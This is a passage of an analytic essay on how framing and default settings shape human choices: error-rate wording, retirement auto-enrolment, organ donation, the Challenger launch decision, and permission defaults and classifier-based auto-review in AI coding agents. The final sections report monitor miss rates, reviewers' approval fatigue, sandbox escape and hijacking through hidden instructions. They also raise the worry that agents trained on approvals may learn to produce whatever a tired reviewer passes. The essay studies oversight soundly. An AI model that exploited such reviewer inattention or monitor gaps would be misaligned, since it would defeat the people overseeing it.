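The interval rules out an effect as large as the one in the disease problem, but not the smaller average effect found for attribute framing, which is the type of framing used here. Kühberger's estimate for the disease problem, a rise from 36% to 64%, corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3.2, or 0.32 in the direction that Hunsicker and colleagues predicted. Piñon and Gambara's average for attribute framing was only 0.26 standard deviations. Multiplying this by 1.81 and taking the exponential, a standard conversion, gives an odds ratio of 1.6, or 0.62 in the predicted direction. An effect of this size would reduce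 the share choosing System C for medicine from 41% to 30%, a difference that a supplier or a regulator would care about.

The participants also saw all three systems side by side, with the same wording for each. If the words "error rate" make every system look slightly worse, the order of preference need not change. Someone who has to approve or reject a single system has no such protection, because a small loss of appeal could be enough to tip the decision. Comparisons are also less safe when one supplier advertises 95% accuracy and another admits to a 10% error rate. A buyer can deal with that by requiring every supplier to report the same measure. (A menu of three options can affect choices in other ways, which a later section covers.)

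Participants' choices had no real consequences, and they spent about seven minutes on the study and received £1.20. People who buy AI systems for an organisation have more time, more information and often advisers, and they may have to bear the consequences of their choice. But Hunsicker and colleagues doubt that such people have much more experience of judging AI systems than the participants did. Framing influenced politicians and aid staff who answered versions of the disease problem despite their professional experience, so there is little reason to assume that experience would prevent it from influencing a procurement officer.

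### How much people trust the system

The wording affected what people thought of the system they had chosen, although any effect on the choices themselves was too small for the experiment to detect. On five-point scales, people who had read accuracy rates rated the system's competence 0.17 points higher, after adjusting for which system they chose, and their trust in it 0.18 points higher. Both differences are about a quarter of a standard deviation, close to Piñon and Gambara's average for attribute framing. People rated only the system they had chosen, so the ratings don't show whether the accuracy wording also improved their view of the other two.

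A supplier can apparently gain some trust by reporting a system's accuracy instead of its error rate, which Hunsicker and colleagues consider an ethical problem. They also suggest that reporting the error rate could make users more alert to mistakes. But they cite research in which explaining a system's weaknesses led users to override it even when it was right.

Jang and colleagues found a similar split between opinions and decisions in *Shaping Choices* (2025), a study of military scenarios. They asked 274 undergraduates to consider an operation that might kill civilians, either a strike on the leader of an armed network or the clearing of explosives from a village. Some students read that the operation had a 50% likelihood of success, and others that it had a 50% likelihood of failure. Those who read about success rated military action as more desirable, at 6.43 on average compared with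 5.88, but were no more likely to say they would take it.

Half of the students read the scenario only in military jargon, and the other half also read a version that an AI had simplified. The simplified text raised desirability from 5.74 to 6.48, a larger difference than the one between success and failure. Jang and colleagues report no corresponding gain in comprehension. An AI-written summary of a technical report may therefore make a proposal more attractive to overseers without helping them understand it better. But the students with the simplified version also read more text, which could account for part of the difference in desirability.

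### Whether people follow its advice

Other experiments examine how people use an AI system's suggestions after the system has been chosen. In *The effect of message framing and timing* (Kim and Song, 2020), people solved a problem with help from an AI. Some first read a positive statement of its performance, some read a negative one, and some read neither. According to Hunsicker and colleagues, the statements gave an 80% accuracy rate or a 20% error rate, and people moved further towards the AI's suggestions after the positive one. But they accepted the suggestions most readily when they had no performance figure. People often expect machines to be nearly perfect, so even "80% accurate" may disappoint them. An overseer who has to rely on a supplier's description may be misled more by a missing figure than by a flattering one.

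Hunsicker and colleagues also describe a 2019 experiment by Septiari and Goedono, in which people accepted a decision aid's recommendations more readily when it was described as "correct in 8 out of 10 cases" than when it was described as "incorrect in 2 out of 10".

Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, found no such effect among 750 people who acted as recruiters. An AI estimated each candidate's chances to help them decide whether to offer an interview. Some saw the estimate as a probability of success, some as a probability of failure and some as both. The wording did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI. Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the candidates' grades and work experience, which appeared above the estimate, drew attention away from its wording. In many earlier framing experiments, people had little other information.

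But the result may also come from how Sánchez Olszewski measured agreement. Recruiters counted as agreeing with the AI if they invited a candidate whose chances were 50% or better, or turned down one whose chances were worse. If the success wording made recruiters more favorable to all candidates, they would agree more often about strong candidates and less often about weak ones, and the two changes could cancel out. More than half of the participants also failed at least one attention check, although the result was the same without them. The effect may also differ between countries. Sánchez Olszewski cites a 2012 study in which the wording of an automated report affected whether Mexican participants, but not American ones, intended to investigate possible fraud.

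Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, varied how the task was framed, not how the AI was described. Their 397 participants turned two dials to look for the best-scoring of 576 combinations, with some trying to gain points and others trying to lose as few as possible. They played two rounds alone and two with an AI that controlled one of the dials. With the AI, people in the loss version tried about 20 fewer combinations than they had alone, compared with 6 fewer in the gain version, and only the loss group's scores got worse. Gurney and colleagues think this group trusted the AI too much. However, the group had also searched more when alone, so it had more effort to cut. The AI gave no advice to accept or reject, so the experiment is evidence about how much work people leave to a machine, not about whether they accept its recommendations.

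What people read about an AI system can make them rely on it more or less. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reports a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a replica of a real system for choosing targets. They tended to resist its advice, especially when many bystanders might be harmed, but resisted it less when it came with an explanation. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people relied less on an AI's writing suggestions after reading a description of its values. Neither study compared describing a system by its accuracy with describing it by its error rate.

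### Accountability

People who expect to justify a decision tend to gather more information and think more carefully, so accountability might reduce framing effects. Hunsicker and colleagues told some participants that they were solely responsible for the choice and would have to be able to justify it. They told the others that their choice would only contribute to the final decision and that they would not have to defend it.

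The odds of preferring a more accurate system were 1.45 times as high among accountable participants as among the others, with an interval from 1.04 to 2.03. Before collecting the data, Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that accountable people would want a system they could explain. The effect was also no longer significant when they excluded the 106 people who failed a question about whether the study had asked them to feel accountable. The researchers decided not to interpret the effect.

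Even a robust effect would show only that accountability changes which system people prefer. A remedy for framing would have to bring the choices of people who read accuracy rates closer to those of people who read error rates, and in this experiment the two groups already chose similarly. Asking overseers to justify their decisions may therefore change those decisions, as it did for some of the local politicians in Sheffer and Loewen's study, without reducing the influence of the wording.

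### Showing people the whole tradeoff

Another approach is to let people explore the available operating points themselves. In an early test, *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2019) built a family of models that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, and an interface with two controls. One control moved the threshold, trading false positives against false negatives. The other moved along a Pareto frontier between total errors and racial disparity, measured as the larger of two gaps between Black and white defendants, one in the number of false positives and one in the number of false negatives. At one threshold, reducing the disparity from 158 to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651, almost three extra errors for each unit of disparity removed.

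Yu and colleagues tested the interface on 286 people online and in interviews with six criminal justice experts, but not on the designers it was meant for. Online participants answered 66% of the questions about tradeoffs correctly when the interface gave the results in plain text, 56% when it used a diagram, and 37% when they had no interface. All three groups rated their own understanding about equally highly. An overseer's feeling of understanding a tradeoff is therefore weak evidence that they understand it, and a short test with right and wrong answers would be better.

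People who understood the tradeoff still chose different settings. On the first control, 29% chose the middle setting, which made the fewest errors overall, and the rest chose settings on either side of it. On the second, 22% minimised disparity and 17% minimised errors. After using the interface, 22% trusted the predictions more and 25% less. One participant who lost trust had noticed that the controls could produce almost any result.

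One expert observed that the interface could clarify a tradeoff but not determine which balance to choose. Another expert described a hypothetical client who considers a false positive three times as bad as a false negative. Under the cost rule, that client should flag only defendants whose probability of reoffending is above 75%. Such an interface becomes more useful once someone has stated a ratio like this.

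*Orbit* (2024) describes a similar tool for people who design search rankings. Of those who used it, 91% said the tradeoffs were easy to understand, compared with 50% of those who worked without it. Those who used the tool were also more likely to explain the tradeoffs to colleagues. The 91% figure is self-reported, and in Yu and colleagues' experiment self-reports did not match real understanding.

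In later experiments, people chose the balance themselves. Participants in *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) chose among options that traded off fairness, accuracy, privacy and security in automated decisions. They favoured the most accurate option when accuracy competed with fairness, except in a hiring scenario, and when it competed with security, except in a prison scenario. As in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, the preferred balance depended on what the system was for, so a vendor's single recommended setting is unlikely to suit every customer.

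People who use a system at work may want a different setting without wanting to choose it themselves. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested an AI that marks arousals, brief awakenings during sleep, for specialists to review. Of eight users, four wanted a higher threshold for marking arousals, one wanted a lower one and three were satisfied. One who wanted it higher said that adding a few missed arousals by hand was less trouble than deleting many false ones. Yet six of the eight opposed a slider for adjusting the threshold. The study suggests offering two or three vetted presets instead. Someone else would then choose the presets and the default.

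## Defaults in savings plans, organ donation and a launch decision

Anyone who offers a sleep specialist two or three presets also has to choose which one applies if the specialist never opens the settings. Employers and governments have had to choose defaults for decades, and their records show what happened when those defaults changed.

### Automatic enrolment

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed the default in its 401(k), an employer-run retirement savings plan. Before the change, employees who wanted to join had to fill in a form or phone, choose how much of their pay to contribute and divide the money among nine funds. From April 1998, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they declined. It set their contribution at 3% of pay and put all of it in a money market fund, a low-risk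 investment similar to a savings account. Employees could change the rate or the fund at any time.

| Employees 3 to 15 months after joining the company | Hired before the change | Hired after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Share who took part in the plan | 37% | 86% |
| Average contribution of those who took part | 7.4% of pay | 4.4% of pay |
| Share of participants who contributed exactly 3% | 11% | 76% |

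The company also began to let employees join sooner, but this doesn't seem to explain the rise. Madrian and Shea compared two earlier groups that weren't enrolled automatically, one of which had become eligible sooner than the other. The groups' participation rates were almost the same, at 49.4% and 48.7%.

Automatic enrolment probably led some people to save less. If it had only brought in people who would otherwise have stayed out, about 53% of new employees would have been contributing 3%. The actual share was 65%, so about 12% of new employees apparently accepted 3% when they would otherwise have chosen a different rate, probably a higher one in most cases. Average contributions, counting employees who contributed nothing, rose from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%, proportionally a much smaller increase than the one in participation.

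New employees also tended to keep the default fund, a money market fund. They put 80% of their contributions in it, while earlier employees put less than 10% there and about 70% in shares. 61% of new employees had both the default rate and the default fund, a combination that only 1% of earlier employees had chosen. Low earners were the most likely to keep both defaults. Among employees earning less than $20,000 a year, 74% did so, compared with 30% of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000.

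### Registered consent and actual donors

Some countries treat people as organ donors only if they sign up, and others treat them as donors unless they object, a policy known as presumed consent. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published an online experiment on how these defaults affect people's choices. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that 82% of participants agreed to donate when donation was the default, 42% when the default was not to donate, and 79% when they had to choose without a default.

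Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries in a chart that became famous. It shows "effective consent" at 4% in Denmark and 86% in Sweden, a similar neighbouring country. The Danish figure counts people who signed up, while the Swedish figure counts people who did not object, some of whom may never have thought about it. The psychologist Dan Ariely has presented the chart as showing the percentage of people willing to donate. Healy (2008) calls this presentation misleading in *Psychology vs Organizations in Organ Procurement*, and Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person’s organs save lives?*, also thinks that popular accounts have confused the story.

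The difference in actual donations is much smaller. After allowing for differences in transplant systems, education and religion, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised the number of deceased donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, an increase of 16%. Families in most countries can still refuse, and hospitals must be able to recover and transplant the organs. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many and stresses investment in transplant infrastructure. Similarly, an AI company shouldn't treat the number of customers who leave its filters on as the number who want them.

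The best default for organ donation depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, as well as on what most people want. Presumed consent registers some people who don't want to donate, and an opt-in system misses some who do. Suppose that 79% of people are willing, as in the group without a default, and that nobody changes their status. Presumed consent then wrongly registers 21% of people, while opt-in misses 79%. Presumed consent is still the worse policy for someone who thinks that registering an unwilling person is more than about 3.8 times as bad as missing a willing one (79 divided by 21).

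### Why people keep the default

Researchers usually give three explanations for why people stick with defaults. Changing a default takes *effort*, both to work out what one wants and to act on it. People may also take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it, which is called *implied endorsement*. Finally, the default can become a *reference point*, as in prospect theory, so that people judge the alternatives by what they would gain or lose by switching.

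The savings plan offers some evidence that people stay with defaults because choosing takes effort. Among automatically enrolled participants, the share with both the default contribution rate and the default fund fell from 92% to 57% over the first 15 months. This is what one would expect if people had been putting off a complicated decision.

But effort doesn't explain what happened to a group of longer-serving employees. The company never enrolled them automatically, so those who joined the plan late had to choose a fund for themselves. Even so, those who joined after the change were much more likely to choose the money market fund than those who had joined before it. Madrian and Shea think that some of them took the default for new employees as the company's advice. (Late joiners may also simply be more cautious investors.)

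Studies of trust also provide evidence for implied endorsement. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. In *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, participants drew conclusions about what policymakers wanted even when there was no default.

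Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, tested all three explanations together. They asked people to imagine that a contractor had fitted 18 light bulbs in their home. The bulbs were either inefficient incandescents, at $9 for the set, or efficient fluorescents, at $54, and the contractor offered to swap them without charging for labour. In the first experiment, with 190 people, 44% chose incandescents when those were already fitted, compared with 20% when fluorescents were. A second experiment with 126 people gave almost the same result.

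People who said they had followed the contractor's apparent wishes were no more likely than others to keep the default, and neither were people who decided quickly. The thoughts people listed did predict their choice. They tended to think first, and more often, of reasons to keep the bulbs they already had. In a third experiment, Dinner and colleagues controlled the order in which people listed their reasons. The default shifted choices by 39 points when people first listed reasons to keep it, but by a statistically insignificant 7 points when they first listed reasons to switch.

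Dinner and colleagues take this as evidence that a default works by changing which reasons come to mind first. The third experiment is weaker evidence than it appears, because the order of the lists could have affected choices independently of the default. Suppose that the default shifts choices by 23 points, as it did in the first two experiments, and that the order of the lists shifts them by 16. The combined shift would be 39 points if both effects favored the same option and 7 if they favored different ones. Whatever the mechanism, a review board could use the method by writing down the case against the default before the case for it.

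The scenario also required little effort, so it can't show how much effort matters when a default is hard to change. The wider literature has the same gap. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two people rate how strongly each mechanism was likely to be involved in each of 58 sets of results. Effects were larger where the raters saw more implied endorsement or a stronger reference point, but ease made no clear difference. These ratings are educated guesses, and few experimenters deliberately vary how hard it is to opt out. Governments sometimes do, as in Chile, where people could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards but later needed a notarised statement.

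The right remedy depends on why people keep the default. If changing it takes effort, the designer can make it easier to change. If people take it as advice, the designer can say whether it is meant as advice. Dinner and colleagues write that if the default works as a reference point, choosing the right one depends on predicting which option people will be happier with.

### How large the effect is

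Jachimowicz and colleagues combined those 58 sets of results, from 73,675 people, and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who took it by about 27 percentage points. This is close to the 28 points that Kühberger estimates for the disease problem.

The average does not reliably predict the effect of any particular default. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. About 2% of the variation came from sampling chance, and the rest came from real differences between studies. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller effects on environmental choices, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

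Jachimowicz and colleagues also tested for publication bias. Their correction raised the estimate to 0.80, which would mean that large effects were missing from the literature. They advise caution about this result because such tests can mislead when studies differ this much. *The Limits of Defaults* notes that more recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

Research on nudges in general is another reason for caution. A *nudge*, such as a default, is a change in how a choice is set up that is meant to influence people while leaving them free to choose. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined studies of many kinds of nudge and found a moderate average effect. When Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for publication bias, they found little evidence that any average effect remained. DellaVigna and Linos found that nudges had much larger effects in trials published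 in academic journals than in trials run by government teams. But the government teams mostly tested letters, reminders and other messages, so their results are weak evidence about defaults.

For automatic enrolment, the more serious problem is that early gains fade. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Judged by first-year contributions and the optimistic assumptions of early research, these policies appear to raise saving by an average of 2.6% of income, but the long-run estimate was 0.6%. Automatic enrolment alone also added 0.6%, and automatic increases on top of it added only 0.2%.

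Choi and colleagues give four reasons for the difference:

- Many employees who are not enrolled automatically join later or raise their contributions, and so catch up.
- Many employees opt out of the yearly increases. In a larger sample of 21 firms, only 43% accepted the first one.
- Many leave before they have a full right to the money their employer has added.
- Employees withdraw 42% of their savings as cash when they leave.

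Employees who have to enrol themselves can catch up quickly. In a graph from NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, their participation climbs from about 25% after one month to 80% after 20 months. Choi and colleagues warn that nine firms is a small sample, and their estimate assumes that people who change jobs behave the same way under a similar plan at the next employer. Even so, a study that stopped after a year would have missed most of what later eroded the gain.

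### The Challenger teleconference

Savers can correct a poor default later, but a spacecraft launch can't be undone. A launch safety review also has a default, which is the outcome if the evidence is inconclusive. The burden of proof determines that default. If engineers must show that the craft is safe, inconclusive evidence delays the launch, but if they must show that it is unsafe, the launch goes ahead.

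The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes how this burden shifted during a teleconference the evening before the launch. Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, was worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had got past seals on that flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

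Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected to the recommendation. George Hardy said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying, and someone pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. When NASA asked for figures, the engineer Roger Boisjoly could not quantify his concern.

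Thiokol's staff then left the line for about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. According to Boisjoly, the senior manager Jerry Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision to recommend launching. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Commission that they did so because they had found the evidence on temperature inconclusive. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next day, killing all seven people on board.

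The conclusion after McDonald's "therefore" follows only if doubt counts in favour of launching. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas a flight review usually requires proof that it is safe. Lund described the same reversal and said he had noticed it only days later. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Their agreement is more convincing because they ended up on opposite sides of the decision.

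The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that the engineers had been looking for a proof that did not exist. Five of the seals held even on Challenger's last flight, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

The burden of proof affects how likely a disaster must be before managers delay a launch. If losing a shuttle and its crew is 99 times as bad as a needless delay, managers should delay whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. If engineers must show that disaster is more likely than not, the threshold rises to 50%, which makes sense only if a needless delay is as bad as losing the shuttle and crew. Boisjoly recalled a colleague saying that the standard that evening was proof beyond a shadow of a doubt, which would put the threshold higher still.

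The case doesn't establish that the shift in the burden of proof caused the launch. Mason said that NASA's remarks made little difference to his thinking. He recalled that the managers had considered tests in which an O-ring still sealed after engineers had cut large pieces out of it, so they had a reason to launch besides the change of standard. A wish to please an important customer could also have led to the decision. Most of the testimony about the shift comes from people looking back on a disaster they were involved in.

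The Commission emphasised other causes. NASA's most senior decision-makers did not know that Thiokol had first advised against the launch or that its engineers still opposed it, and the Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. It also traced the accident to a faulty joint that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat as an acceptable risk. A default does little to protect anyone if the person who wants to go ahead can routinely set it aside. NASA had already created a default against flying when Mulloy placed a formal constraint on later launches after a seal problem in 1985, but he then waived it for six flights in a row.

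The accident shows that the burden of proof can reverse during a meeting without the participants noticing, even when a formal procedure requires contractors to certify in writing that their equipment is ready to fly. One accident can't show how common such reversals are, since nobody investigates a review in which the burden shifted and the flight went well.

Companies that review AI models for release will probably often face inconclusive evidence. In Kaur's calculation, 520 clean tests barely changed the odds between two possible rates of a rare harm. After a result like that, the outcome depends largely on the default. A company can guard against an unnoticed reversal of the default by writing down, before testing, what it will do if the results are unclear.

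### Making people choose

Another approach, known as *active choice*, is to set no default and require everyone to answer. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, active choice gave almost the same result as presumed consent, which suggests that the opt-in default had been holding back people who were willing to donate. Active choice also produces better records, because a recorded "yes" can no longer come from someone who never saw the question.

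The disadvantage of requiring an active choice is that everybody has to spend time on it, including people with no view. When Virginia required people to answer a question about organ donation, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. An active choice also still needs a rule for people who don't answer. If reviewers don't make a decision in a safety review, the launch or release either goes ahead or it doesn't, so there is always a default.

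A small board with a serious decision to make can combine the two approaches. A rule can require each member to record a vote and the reasons for it, and block the release until all of them have done so. This takes a few hours of work by people whose job is to decide. Asking every chatbot user to choose a refusal threshold would take far more time in total, and most users would know too little about error rates to choose well.

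Active choice is also harder to justify when the options are complicated. Madrian and Shea think that participation was low before automatic enrolment mainly because employees put off a decision with almost unlimited possible answers. Automatic enrolment let them start with a simpler choice between saving 3% of their pay in one fund and not joining. Forcing them to complete the original form would have ended the delay but would not have made them better at choosing among nine funds.

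## Default settings in AI assistants and coding agents

People who use an AI assistant or a coding agent also oversee it. They can pick a more careful model, refuse an action or tighten a filter, but the company that supplies the system sets the defaults that apply if they don't. Users encounter these defaults every time they work, whereas an employee who accepts a default savings rate may not think about it again for years.

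### OpenAI's model router

Before August 2025, ChatGPT users chose a model from a menu. Most stayed with GPT-4o, a fast general model. Few switched to reasoning models such as o3, which work through a problem at length before answering and usually do better on hard questions. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it replaced the menu with a *router*, a program that reads each message and sends it to either a fast model or a reasoning model.

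A few days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Free users could already ask for reasoning before the change, within limits, so effort or habit had probably kept some of them from doing so. But OpenAI changed the models at the same time as the menu. GPT-5 reasoned better than the models it replaced, and many subscribers would have tried its reasoning in the first week under any default. To isolate the router's effect, OpenAI would have had to give some users the new models with the old menu.

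Many users disliked the change. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o and other models without notice, and some people had built their work around them or missed GPT-4o's warmer manner. The router also broke down on the first day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and let users choose between automatic, fast and reasoning modes. In December 2025 it removed the router for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, who then got a fast model by default and had to select reasoning themselves. Reasoning is slower and costs OpenAI more to run, so the reversal is weak evidence about how much reasoning users want.

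In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then, only paying subscribers could select it, and nobody had it as a default. The figure measures how many people selected the model themselves, and far more may have preferred it.

Professional users seem to depart from defaults more readily. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Only 27% said they usually kept the tool's default model, while 73% matched the model to the difficulty of the task. Cost also mattered, and only 9% said that prices and usage limits had no effect on how they used agents.

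### What a 97% approval rate shows

A coding agent edits files and runs commands to carry out a software task. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), its agent, Claude Code, could read files by default but had to ask for permission before changing anything or running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Anthropic takes such figures as a sign of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

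A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are tired. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, and someone who approves 97% is refusing too many. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak), from the makers of the coding tool Cursor, describes a classifier that checks an agent's actions before they run. The classifier can't get tired, yet it blocks only about 4% of the actions it reviews. That is close to the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code's users reject, although the two sets of actions differ.

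Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which Anthropic reads as evidence that they examine plans more closely than single commands. That may be true, but plans are also easier to disagree with. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, but is unlikely to reject a routine command, such as one that lists the files in a folder, for that reason.

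Developers' accounts suggest that they review agents' permission requests selectively. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible way to use limited attention.

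The best test of whether people check what they approve is to include a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. All of these commands were dangerous, so it is hard to attribute the decline to later requests deserving approval. Some of the decline may come from testers who click quickly and therefore see more prompts.

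The testers were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. Developers responsible for a live system would probably catch more than 13.6%, but how much more is unclear, because the people with the most at stake don't seem to be the most careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Of the respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long respondents had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

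Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were about as likely as other developers to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). Reviewing code doesn't make up for a careless approval, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

### Experience and automatic approval

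Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic describes this as trust building steadily, but adds that some of the rise may come from people changing a cautious default to suit their preferences. Those who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, because people who dislike the agent stop using it.

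The manual default was unusual because keeping it took effort. Employees could keep their savings plan's default by doing nothing, but users who kept manual approval had to answer prompts all day. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained of having to click something every ten seconds. This effort drove many users away from the default. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to let some commands run without asking. Most of these rules were so broad that they amounted to permission for anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

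Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic argues that they have switched from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but most interruptions seem to be about getting the work right. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to give the agent missing technical context or correct it, followed by the agent being slow or excessive. Developers gave similar reasons in the survey by Wu and colleagues, where 65% stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more requests without close review, and were no more likely to use other safeguards.

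### Sandboxes and automatic review

One of the two ways vendors have responded is the *sandbox*, which confines the agent to certain folders and network addresses. The agent can work freely within these limits and needs permission only to go outside them. Anthropic introduced a sandbox for Claude Code in October 2025 and stressed that it has to limit both file and network access. An agent that can reach the whole internet can leak secrets, and one that can change any file can break out of the sandbox. A sandbox does not depend on anybody's attention, but it takes work to configure, and many useful tasks need access to something outside it.

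The other response is to have a model approve the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview of such a mode in March. Reading files and editing them inside the project happen without review, and a classifier checks nearly everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to take over.

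The classifier has two stages, and Anthropic publishes error rates for each, which makes its operating point unusually easy to examine.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 from real use | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 from real use | 6.6% | 17% |

Suppose that one in 1,000 reviewed actions is dangerous. Out of a million actions, the second stage avoids blocking about 80,900 harmless ones but lets through 104 more dangerous ones, or about 778 fewer wrongful blocks for each extra miss. Adding the second stage is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 778 times as bad as a wrongful block. After a wrongful block, the agent normally has to make one more attempt, whereas a missed action could wipe a company's database, so a cautious overseer could reasonably want the stricter setting for some work.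 But the test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic writes that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the user was doing before. It is a large improvement for someone who has switched off all checks, but may be a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt with care. Anthropic says the mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In prospect theory's terms, the reader's current practice is the reference point that determines whether the same miss rate counts as a gain or a loss.

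In August 2026, Anthropic based its argument on the typical user. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. It missed 116, and testers blocked only six of them, so adding these testers as a second check would have caught about 5% of the commands it missed.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Self-selection could also explain why people in auto mode at business customers complete about 25% more code changes, since productive developers may have been quicker to adopt it. In a test by the firm Trajectory Labs, none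 of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. With all permission checks off, only 0.09% of attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded, so most of the protection in that test came from the models.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Users can switch back with a keystroke, and administrators can set a different default for their organisation or disable the mode. A project's settings file cannot turn it on, so people who download someone else's code do not also take on that person's attitude to risk. In late October Anthropic began extending the default to most of its other apps. Gomes and McPeak report that automatic review is the default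 for new Cursor users, while existing users have to enable it.

Any rise in the use of auto mode since August would be poor evidence that defaults influence users' choices, because other factors could also explain it. A week before auto mode became the default, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the extra computation that the classifier uses. It also warned that users who had set another default might see a prompt inviting them to change. Auto mode also saves users a lot of clicking.

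### Whether fewer prompts would get more attention

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that problems with human oversight come from how companies design agents. Users have to do their job while supervising an agent that produces more steps than anyone can read. People who stop doing a task themselves also gradually lose the skill they would need to spot a mistake in it, a point the paper takes from Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation in 1983. The paper adds a danger particular to AI. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to produce whatever a tired person will approve without checking.

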